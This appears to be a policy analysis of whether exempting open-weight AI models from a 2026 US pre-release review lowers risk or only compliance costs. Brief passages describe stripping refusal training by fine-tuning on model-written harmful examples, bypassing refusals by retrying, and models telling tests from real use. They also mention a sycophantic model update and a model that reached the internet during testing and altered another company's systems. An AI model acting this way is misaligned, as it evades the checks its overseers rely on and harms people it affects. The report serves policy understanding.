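# Whether exempting open-weight AI models from frontier-model review lowers risk or only paperwork

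## Open weights, pre-release review and what the question asks

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, anyone can download. Whoever has the weights can run the model and alter it. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service that the developer or a licensed host runs. Governments have begun to test the most capable models before public release, and in August 2026 the US government briefed companies on a voluntary scheme for such testing. The scheme excludes open-weight models. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), only a closed-source model can count as a "covered frontier model", the US term for a model that falls under the review.

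That exclusion (the exemption) saves some developers work. People who have looked at it disagree about whether it also makes anyone safer or less safe.

### What a download gives that a service does not

A model gets its weights from training, an expensive process in which computers repeatedly adjust the numbers to improve the outputs. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The trained weights are a set of files that costs almost nothing to copy.

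Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access to a model, from none outside the company, through chatbots and programming interfaces (channels through which other software sends requests to a model), to full release of weights, training data and code. The important threshold here is in the middle of that range, where outsiders can first download the model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so "open source" overstates what the public gets. But people can run or change a model without its training data. Licence terms are also a weak substitute for control. Meta's licence ruled out military use of its open-weight models, but they allegedly ended up in Chinese military projects.

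Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, names five properties that distinguish downloadable models: more people can access them, users can customise them further, users can run and adapt them on local machines, the developer cannot revoke access, and the developer cannot monitor or moderate their use.

When a model runs locally, requests to it stay on the user's own computers. A hospital can therefore process patient records without sending them to a technology company, and a fraudster can use the model with the same privacy.

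People usually change a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a comparatively small set of examples. They fine-tune open-weight models for minority languages, legal drafting or medical notes, and also to answer requests that the developer trained the models to refuse. Some companies also sell fine-tuning of closed models, but they keep the weights on their own servers and can cut a customer off.

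Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. If a hosting site removes a model, casual users may give up looking for it, but every existing copy will still work.

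*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk at the top end comes mostly from well-resourced actors. But a single capable team can strip out a model's safeguards and upload the result. People who could never have done this themselves can then download that version, provided they can find the hardware to run it.

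### Which safeguards survive release

Developers protect a model at two levels. System-level safeguards surround a hosted model and include filters that block dangerous requests or replies, monitoring for misuse, and bans on abusive accounts. Model-level safeguards are part of the weights. The most familiar is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests.

Downloading a model's weights brings along only the safeguards built into the model. A developer can publish its filters alongside the weights, which Casper and colleagues consider valuable, but a user can trivially disable them. Refusal training is part of the weights, but whether it lasts depends on who has them. Tse and colleagues cite research in which training on a small number of harmful examples undid it. An attacker does not need to collect these examples, because the model will write them when prompted.

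Sometimes people can get past a model's refusals without tampering with it. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body, gave hacking tasks to the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro. The model occasionally refused, mainly on reverse engineering, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

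Keeping hazardous material out of the training data is a sturdier model-level measure, since an attacker cannot recover knowledge that the model never had. Casper and colleagues report that filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks in some experiments but did not work on gpt-oss in another. A developer also has to filter the data before training, long before any reviewer sees a finished model.

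Open-weight and closed models differ partly in degree. People jailbreak closed models by finding prompts that get round the refusals, and customers have used fine-tuning services to override the guardrails on hosted ones. But a company that notices can close an account or patch a filter for every user at once.

### What a pre-release review is

In a pre-release review, a government or other outside body tests a model before it becomes generally available. Public bodies that test AI models include UK AISI and, in the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST.

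Zhang describes three main methods of testing models for misuse risks such as weapons and hacking. Automated assessments are large sets of tasks with scored answers. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. Human uplift trials compare how well people do a task with and without the model. All three are better at detecting danger than at establishing safety. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor whom Zhang quotes, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes this harder.

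A test result reduces risk only if someone acts on it. After a bad result, a developer might retrain the model, add filters, postpone the release, restrict it to selected users or cancel it. With an open-weight model, filters are not an option, and the developer has to take any of the other steps before uploading the weights.

How much a review can require depends on its design. The US scheme rests on an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which provides for voluntary government access of up to 30 days and expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. The order also lets developers and the government choose trusted partners to receive a model early. This creates a defender-first window, in which chosen defenders can use the model before the public can, for example to find and patch holes in critical software.

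Nothing about open weights makes such an arrangement impossible. Before publishing GLM-5.3, Z.AI had vetted security partners evaluate it in controlled settings, then widened access through its own service, and released the weights only once the safety evaluations were complete. (The account comes from Tse and colleagues, so Z.AI is describing its own conduct.)

### Frontier, lag and marginal risk

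The frontier consists of the most capable models at a given date. Companies often have stronger models than they have released, so "public frontier" refers to the best models that outsiders can use.

Lag is the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that performs equally well. UK AISI measured it by running open and closed models on the same hacking tasks, finding the earlier closed model whose results matched an open model's, and counting the months between their releases. For the models it tested in mid-2026, the lag was four to seven months. Lag depends on the test, so a model can trail by more on one skill than on another. Developers whose models trail can shorten the lag through distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

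AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar capabilities may be available without the same safeguards.

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. It can be negative if the release helps defenders more than attackers. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a high-level consensus that openness should be judged by its marginal risk compared with closed models and other technologies. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues had already proposed a way to assess this, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises in six steps. The analyst specifies the threat, establishes the risk that exists without open models, establishes what defences already exist, presents evidence that releasing the weights adds risk, estimates how hard the added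 risk would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

Bengio and colleagues point out a weakness in the concept. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a long series of releases can add up to a large increase in risk even if each adds only an acceptable amount.

Marginal risk is also easy to confuse with the exemption's effect on risk. Marginal risk is the difference in risk between releasing a model's weights and not releasing them. Developers can release weights with or without the exemption. The exemption changes whether anyone outside the company gets to test the model first. A release could carry a large marginal risk that the exemption does not affect, because the developer would have released the same model after a review.

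### The accounting

An exemption removes a compliance burden by definition, because an exempt developer doesn't have to prepare for a review or wait for one. This is true regardless of the evidence about AI risk.

Risk takes a little more work. Let H be the expected harm from an open-weight model that its developer releases without review. A review would prevent some harm, P, and might cause some, C, so expected harm with review is H − P + C. Exempting the model moves the world from H − P + C back to H. The difference is P − C, or in words:

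*change in risk from exempting = harm that review would have prevented − harm that review would have caused*

H cancels out, so the risk added by the exemption depends on what the review would have done. The model's danger or usefulness alone doesn't determine it.

Three answers are then possible. If review would have done more harm than good, for example by keeping a useful tool from defenders while attackers had something comparable, exempting open-weight models lowers risk. If review would have prevented more harm than it caused, exempting them raises risk. And if review would have altered nothing that matters, risk stays where it was and the exemption saves only paperwork. (It would also stay put if P and C were both large and happened to be equal, but nobody seems to argue for that.)

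MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that the exemption raises risk. He cites version 1.1 of Meta's Muse Spark, a closed model that reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy argues that this shouldn't exempt the newer model from the same testing. He also addresses the objection that review is pointless because users can strip an open model's safeguards, in some cases within minutes. He replies that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, and that this is no reason to omit them. This is a fair defence of including safeguards, but it doesn't establish how large P is, which depends on how many of the relevant users would remove them.

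For P to be large through what reviewers find, several things have to go right in a row. The model has to enter the review, which is doubtful for foreign developers under a voluntary US scheme: a lobbyist whom Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes said it was "never going to be the right tool" for the leading Chinese open models. The reviewers have to detect the danger. The developer has to respond with a change that outlasts the download, or by holding the weights back. Finally, the people who would have misused the model must lack a good substitute. As a rough product:

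*P ≈ chance that the model enters review × chance that reviewers find the problem × chance that the finding changes the release in a lasting way × harm that the change averts, allowing for substitutes*

If any factor in that chain is zero, the whole product is zero. Review can then reduce risk only through delay. A review that takes time postpones misuse even if the reviewers find nothing, and 30 days may help if defenders spend them patching.

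C depends largely on the same 30 days. Defenders use open-weight models too, often because they can adapt them and run them on their own infrastructure, and a delay stops them from making fixes they would have made in that time. The size of that loss depends on whether they already have a closed model that does the job and whether the review gives some of them early access. C also includes any safety research that a delay holds up and any false confidence that a flawed review creates. Tse and colleagues warn that the methods for evaluating safeguards can make them look more durable than they are, and a developer who passes a flawed review may publish weights that it would otherwise have withheld.

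P and C both vary with the model, the actors and the period. For a model well behind the frontier, attackers and defenders both have substitutes, so P and C are probably both small. For the first open-weight model to match the best closed ones at hacking, both could be large, and it is hard to predict which would be larger. The rules may also change. US officials said in August that they were considering extending the review to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. The government had still not published the framework by mid-October, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

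Over a longer period, the exemption can also affect which models developers release with open weights, a choice the sum above treats as fixed. If a developer publishes weights to skip the review, both the harm and any good from that release are effects of the exemption.

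## The 2026 US review framework and its exemption for open models

The exemption is part of a review scheme that the Trump administration put together between May and August 2026. The executive order behind the scheme is public, but the framework that implements it and contains the exemption is unpublished. Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who heard about it at White House meetings and then spoke to reporters.

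### The abandoned May draft

By early May, officials were considering an order that could have several agencies test new AI models for safety. According to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), they were also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI used by federal, state and local government. One source said this work had begun before the release of Mythos, the Anthropic model that set off a cybersecurity scare that spring.

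President Trump was due to sign a draft order on May 21. He rejected it a few hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, raised concerns, according to an analysis by a lobbying firm, BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump said that day that he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI. (The quotation is from binarybreakaway (2026), in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*.)

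The version Trump signed on June 2 cut the voluntary review from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). A 90-day review would have given defenders up to three times as long to patch their systems, but everyone else would have had to wait just as much longer for a useful model.

### Executive Order 14409

In the signed order, Trump gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to produce a benchmark and a voluntary framework. The benchmark is a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, with a threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model has reached that threshold after consulting other officials. Developers can use the framework to ask whether a model still in development is covered,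 to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and to help choose the trusted partners who get the model early.

In the White House text, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model "to other trusted partners", though press reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The order doesn't limit how long those partners can have the model before the public does, so the full delay could exceed 30 days.

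Other parts of the order make the head start more useful to defenders. Trump told Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks, local utilities and other operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. He also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

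The benchmark measures hacking ability. As worded, the order would not cover a model that was alarmingly good at biology but ordinary at hacking, whether its weights were open or closed. The exemption therefore mainly affects cyber risk.

The order doesn't mention open or closed weights. Officials introduced that distinction in the framework, and they could drop it without a new presidential order. The order also doesn't authorise compulsory licensing, so if the framework had covered open models, developers would have submitted them voluntarily.

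In practice, companies find such invitations hard to refuse. In June, before the framework existed, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The same month, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which essentially forced Anthropic to withdraw them. When the administration lifted the limits on GPT-5.6 in July, Axios reported that a White House official disputed that it had given OpenAI a "green light", saying companies don't need one. Conner still calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

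Since officials did all this without the framework, being exempt from it wouldn't necessarily protect an open-model developer from a similar request.

### The August 4 briefing

On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. On August 4 officials went through the framework with companies at staff-level meetings.

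According to people briefed on those meetings, a covered frontier model is one that is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a national security risk. Axios reported that neither "state of the art" nor "national security risk" is clearly defined. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the relevant capabilities are in cybersecurity and hacking, and that performance benchmarks determine whether a model has them. This account is narrower and fits the order better.

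Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. During the 30 days, employees have limited access to the model, which is kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review. These precautions would do less for a model whose developer plans to post the weights online a month later than for one its developer means to keep secret, but they would still protect the defenders' head start.

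Open models fall outside the definition, so their developers are not asked to submit them before release. Under another clause, nothing in the framework should be interpreted as restricting open models that are already released. That clause governs only the interpretation of this framework, so Congress or an agency could still restrict a released model under some other power.

It's also unclear how many models the exemption removes from review. Ramkumar's sources expected the framework to apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but thought SpaceX and Meta might not have to take part. If closed models somewhat behind the leaders don't count as state of the art, open models that trail by several months don't either, and their developers would avoid review even without the exemption. POLITICO's reporters noted that open models did not yet match the top American ones (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett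 (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). On this reading, the exemption matters only once an open model reaches the frontier.

But the order's wording also permits a threshold at a fixed level of ability. Open models would cross such a threshold some months after closed models did, so the exemption would start to matter while open models still trailed closed ones. Only people with access to the classified threshold know whether it is fixed.

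### Why some headlines named American models and others Chinese ones

Press reports conflicted on who had gained the exemption. Ramkumar wrote that it covered open models "made by U.S. companies". Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, used similar words, as did the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in 新华网's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). Another report, however, was headlined *US spares Chinese AI models from safety testing framework*. Dahlkamp and colleagues reported only that the policy would not apply to open models.

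The exemption depends on whether a model is open, and many of the best open models are Chinese, so it exempts those too. But the government designed the review for American developers, the only ones it could expect to take part, and the exemption makes a practical difference to them.

Saying that the exemption "spares" Chinese labs is misleading, because it implies that they would otherwise have faced tests. A source told Axios that the scheme relies on companies that want to be in the US government's "good graces", and that China "doesn't care about that". Without the exemption, the review could have covered Nvidia, an American developer of open models, but it still would not have covered Chinese labs.

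### The reasons for the exemption and the people who wanted it

When the exemption became known, the White House didn't explain it. Tech Brew, a business newsletter, suggested that a review would be fairly ineffective when anyone can download the weights and remove the safeguards. It said the bigger reason was probably competition, since leaving open models out might encourage American companies to build more of them as alternatives to cheap Chinese ones.

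Some evidence supports the second explanation. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, whose office has a role in designing the framework under the order, said in an interview that the administration was "extremely interested in looking at ways to build US open source" and wanted the world to prefer it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

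The two reasons have different implications for risk. If people can remove whatever safeguards a review adds, then the review prevents little harm and the exemption adds little risk. The competition argument doesn't depend on reviews being ineffective. An official could believe that a review would prevent real harm and still think wider use of American models mattered more.

On July 24, shortly before the briefing, a long list of companies and investors signed a joint letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, but not Anthropic. The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that prohibition was the wrong response. They argued that defenders need models comparable to the advanced AI attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single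 points of failure. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

The letter mostly argues against banning open weights and doesn't mention pre-release review. A voluntary test of up to 30 days is much less restrictive than a ban, so someone could agree with the whole letter and still want the test. The signatories say that openness lets many outsiders examine a model and find its weaknesses. This is a real advantage, but most of those outsiders get the model only once it is released, and the developer can't take it back after that.

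Nvidia also had direct access to the people making the decision. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Trump in the week before the briefing, according to Mitchell. Huang's requests are not public, so it's hard to say how much the meetings affected the decision.

### The plan to cover frontier-level open models

Officials were unsure about the exemption from the start, telling companies at the August 4 meeting that they might extend the framework to open models. Xinhua reported the next day that open models exempt at first might need review later if their abilities jumped.

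On August 12, WIRED reported that officials would almost certainly revise the framework. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) summarised the report in *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026). A White House official told WIRED that the framework would probably include open models within the next few months. Open models would be tested before release once they reached the same "frontier" level as Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Participation would stay voluntary for now, largely because Trump maintained that formal regulation would help China overtake the United States.

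National security was one motive for the change, but officials also worried about a double standard. If only closed models could get the government's approval, businesses might hesitate to use open models, even cheaper ones. Some officials feared that this would discourage American companies from making open models, when the exemption was meant to encourage them. Officials also admitted privately that a test of up to 30 days could hold back AI development, so they saw commercial risks in both covering open models and exempting them. Separately, a developer would bear the cost of going through a review, but might choose to do so to get the approval.

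The plan leaves open whether "frontier" means a fixed level, such as that of GPT-5.6, or the level of the best closed models at the time. The administration lifted its limits on GPT-5.6 in July, and the UK AI Security Institute found that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tasks. If that lag holds, an open model would match GPT-5.6 at hacking between November 2026 and February 2027. But if "frontier" moves with the best closed models, an open model that keeps trailing them will never qualify, and the extension will have no effect.

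As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the White House has extended the framework. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported on October 6 that the government had used the reviews for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the same companies that people in August had expected the framework to cover.

### What the Super Intelligence Force has changed

Since then, a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has taken over much of the administration's AI policy. On September 29 Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and a few days later he announced the task force to put the accord into practice. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and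 Bessent (Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that members also agreed at that meeting to commission a report from the president's science advisers. The advisers will assess the risks from attacks on computer systems and essential services, from biology, and from other technology with both peaceful and harmful uses. They will also examine who controls models and who is accountable for them. Members did not consider any new legislation or regulation, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

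The task force may still discuss open weights. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, included open-weight security among the priorities he proposed for it (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). But the task force's members disagree about oversight. Curi reports that Bessent and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, have worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the model reviews. Sacks and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the task force's vice chairs, are wary of anything that might slow development.

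Michael is also in charge of building a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. It would be less effective for open models than for closed ones, because developers can't monitor downloaded copies.

The Commerce Department manages the reviews, and its AI testing centre, formerly CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. The same concerns would apply if the framework were extended to open models, because the White House wants the world to adopt American open models and would have a stake in their test results.

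### What outsiders cannot judge

The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner wrote about the questions this left open. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups had called in September for its release. The campaign group Protect Democracy filed a records request and sued, and the government handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these pages revealed the framework only "very partly".

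There is a reasonable case for keeping part of the scheme secret, because publishing a hacking benchmark could help developers game it and might also help attackers. The order classifies only the benchmarking process, but a White House official told Axios that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that the benchmark might need to be classified but told Mitchell, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works."

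Outsiders can't tell how the framework treats a model whose developer plans to publish the weights but hasn't yet. Z.AI offered GLM-5.3 through its own service before it published the weights. If an American company did the same with a frontier model, the framework might treat it as a covered model for the first few weeks, while it was closed, or exempt it because the weights were due to be published. A company that wanted to avoid review would need to know which rule applied.

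Outsiders also can't estimate how much defenders gain from early access, because they don't know who gets it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the identity of the "trusted partners" was unclear. Early access would help defenders much more if it went to the people who maintain widely used software than if it went to a few large contractors.

The government has now examined models from three leading companies, but neither the public nor most open-model developers can find out the results, which are the most useful missing information. If reviewers discovered dangers that the developers had missed, and the developers then changed something before release, that would be good evidence that reviewing open models could prevent harm too. If reviewers found nothing new, the case for exempting open models would be stronger.

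Because the framework is unpublished, the White House could also end the exemption without announcing it. Officials could change the definition of a covered model and tell only the companies they wanted to review. Open-source developers, who Stan says were largely left out of the August preview, might be among the last to learn of the change.

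## What the exemption saves developers

Developers of open-weight models can skip the wait of up to 30 days and the secure storage, access logs and limits on staff access that come with it. The administrative work costs little compared with building a frontier model. The wait could cost far more than that work if a competitor soon releases something better.

### Money and staff time

The executive order contains no cost estimate and the framework is secret, so any estimate of a review's cost has to come from similar rules. The closest official figure comes from a 2024 proposal by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to require companies training the largest models to report every quarter on their training plans, security and safety tests. BIS estimated in the Federal Register (2024) that the reporting would take all affected companies, which it expected to number no more than 15,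 a combined 5,000 hours a year.

Reporting would take each company 333 hours a year if all 15 report, according to Rinehart (2025) in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* At about $100 an hour, the rate that economists working for California assumed for lawyers, each company would spend roughly $33,000 a year.

Trade groups told BIS that its estimate was much too low. An executive at a payments company guessed that reporting would cost each developer between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. Rinehart asked three chatbots to estimate the first year's work, and their answers ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. None of this is strong evidence, but official estimates of paperwork have a poor record too. In 2018, the US Government Accountability Office reviewed 200 of them and found one that was too low by as much as $270 million. Still, even the executive's highest guess is less than 1% of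 the cost of a $100 million model, and leading models cost several times that.

BIS estimated only the cost of reporting, but a review also involves testing. The Future Society, a group that wanted binding rules for general-purpose models, estimated the cost of both in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The analysis used a strict draft of the EU's AI Act that would have covered open-weight models as well as closed ones. It assumed that a developer would need five extra staff for at least three months, on San Francisco salaries, and would fail its first outside evaluation and have to pay for a second.

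The total compliance cost was about €0.8 million for a model that took €61 million to build, or 1.34%, and about €1.4 million for a model that took €2 billion, or 0.07%. Compliance therefore costs smaller developers proportionally more, because much of the work is the same whatever the size of the model. These are an advocate's rough figures from three years ago, but even if they were five times too low, compliance would still cost less than half a percent of what the largest model took to build.

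Some estimates for the EU's rules are much higher. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites estimates of up to 17% of an AI system's total cost and, for some types of system, up to €400,000. Germany's statistical office estimated that a "high-risk" system would cost about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. But a high-risk system can be as modest as software for screening job applicants. Applying the 17% figure to a frontier model would be a mistake, because the amount of documentation doesn't grow in proportion to the cost of training.

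Testing also uses computing power. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had spent 700,000 GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip) attacking its own systems before the limited release of GPT-5.6, and planned two more weeks of tests by people. At an assumed $3 per GPU hour, the computing would cost $2.1 million. But OpenAI ran these tests itself, and a careful developer of open-weight models would run similar ones with or without a government review. The exemption therefore saves this money only for developers who would test less without a review.

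The cost of senior staff's time is harder to estimate. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had a "collaborative back and forth" with the commerce and treasury secretaries in the weeks before GPT-5.6's wide release, according to a July report by Fortune (2026). OpenAI can spare an executive for such talks, but a lab with fifty employees might have to send its founders.

Secure storage could also cost an open-weight developer more than a closed one, which already has to guard its weights. A company that plans to publish its weights has less reason to have already set up expensive protection.

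### What a 30-day wait costs

Developers dislike waiting. Before Trump cut the maximum review from 90 days to 30, some industry officials pushed for 14, according to BGR. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider allowing for up to 30 days in their release schedules. When the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, Altman told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Tech Brew. The general release came about two weeks after the limited one. Meta and SpaceXAI, which were trying to catch up, released updated models that same week, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

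None of these statements includes a dollar figure. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) also gives no dollar figure for Anthropic's latest delay. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote on November 30 of accepting "costly delays". Anthropic nevertheless chose to hold a model back for six weeks, longer than the maximum review, and Amodei said the delay could go on past January. So at least one frontier company thinks it can bear a wait of this length. But Anthropic chose its delay because it had found a problem with its safeguards, whereas a review imposes a delay before anybody knows whether there is a problem.

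Suppose instead that an American company is further back, and its new open-weight model matches a closed model released four months earlier. Four months is the short end of the lag that the UK AI Security Institute measured on hacking tasks. If the company has to wait 30 days, its model will come out five months behind, which widens the gap by a quarter.

The share of the model's value that the company loses to a one-month review depends on when somebody publishes a better model. Suppose a Chinese lab, which doesn't wait for American reviewers, will publish one four months after the American company's planned release date. The review cuts the company's time with the best open-weight model from four months to three, a loss of a quarter. If the Chinese model is a year away, the company loses only a twelfth of its time in the lead, and if it is three weeks away, the American model never leads.

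In an example with invented figures, an open-weight company would earn $2 million a month from hosting its model until the Chinese one replaces it, for a total of $8 million. A month's delay for review costs it $2 million of that. A closed developer at the frontier has a new model that would bring in an extra $200 million a month. If its main rivals go through the same review, their next models are also a month late, so the leader still gets its full run of sales, starting a month later. The closed developer has far more revenue delayed but may permanently lose a smaller share of it.

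This understates what a closed developer loses during the review. As Axios reported in June, the leading labs also compete with Chinese open-weight models, which are released without the 30-day wait. Some customers would switch to those models during the wait and not return.

Many open-weight developers don't make their money from their models. Nvidia sells chips, and its customers can use them to run someone else's model while they wait for Nvidia's. A month's delay in releasing a model would hurt Nvidia much less than it would hurt a startup whose income comes from hosting its own model.

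Limits on staff access could add to the delay, because AI companies use unreleased models in their own work and losing access to one for a month might slow development of the next. Johnson reports that Anthropic has limited employees' use of the model it is holding back and will experiment with waiting two weeks before using frontier models to train future ones. An open-weight developer behind the frontier faces less risk of this delay, since its staff can rent a better closed model for the month where the owner's terms allow it.

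### Not having to ask whether a model is covered

A closed developer somewhat behind the leaders may not know whether the review applies to its next model. It can ask the government, but it can't check the answer because the benchmark is classified. People briefed on the framework also told Ramkumar that companies and the White House could interpret "state-of-the-art capabilities" differently.

Critics with very different politics have complained about this. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, wrote that companies need "clear rules, not constantly changing dictates" (Fortune, 2026, published the day of the August briefing). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, predicted something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

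For now, an open-weight developer doesn't have to work out whether its model needs a review. That might matter more than saving the 30 days to a lab that is close enough to the frontier to worry about a review but would probably never have had one.

Companies plan models many months ahead, and officials said in August that they would probably extend the review to frontier-level open models. A company that starts training today therefore can't be sure that the exemption will still exist when it finishes. If it leaves a spare month in its schedule for a possible review, it loses part of the time the exemption was supposed to save.

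Exempt developers also miss out on whatever protection a review provides. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the voluntary review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns came up later. A company that took part can at least point out that the government saw the model first.

### Which developers gain

Most small developers gain nothing directly from the exemption, because nobody was going to review their models. Mitchell's sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems, whether or not they publish their weights.

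The 2024 BIS proposal shows that a rule for the largest models applies to few companies. BIS put the number above its thresholds at between zero and 15, described them all as "well-resourced technology companies", and certified that the rule would have no significant effect on small businesses. It defined a small business as one with revenue of at most $47 million a year. The Future Society estimated the total investment behind a model at BIS's threshold, including the chips, at nearly €2 billion. Training has become cheaper since then, and the current framework measures hacking ability instead of computing power, so a smaller company might cross its threshold, but only by building one of the best hacking models in the world.

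ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) makes a better argument for small projects. The think tank argued that reporting rules could burden open-source projects disproportionately, because these don't fit traditional ideas of ownership and possession. BIS wanted to know, for instance, who possessed a model's weights and how they protected them, and a volunteer project with copies all over the world would struggle to answer. But a single company trains each of the open-weight models nearest the frontier, and it knows where the weights are until it releases them.

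The direct saving goes to the few American companies that can publish weights near the frontier. Nvidia is the clearest case. Meta may be another, since it has said it will publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Tech Brew reported in June that Meta had faced pressure to submit its models for review. OpenAI would benefit if it published a much stronger successor to gpt-oss. Chinese labs save almost nothing, because they were unlikely to volunteer for review.

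Other companies gain indirectly. Startups that build products on American open-weight models can get new ones up to a month earlier, and companies that sell hardware or hosting benefit when more people run their own models. Plenty of large businesses of this kind support open weights. Rigsby's *25 Tech Companies Urge U.S. Policymakers Not to Restrict Open-Weight AI Models* lists IBM, Palantir and Dell among the companies behind July's joint letter, alongside smaller organisations such as Hugging Face and Mozilla. That doesn't make their arguments wrong, but it's a reason to be careful with the idea that the exemption mainly helps small labs.

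The exemption helps companies that are trying to catch up, as Nolan notes, because they have fewer obstacles than the leaders. A well-funded newcomer could publish its model's weights and reach the market without the wait that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google face.

### The smaller labs' complaint about secret rules

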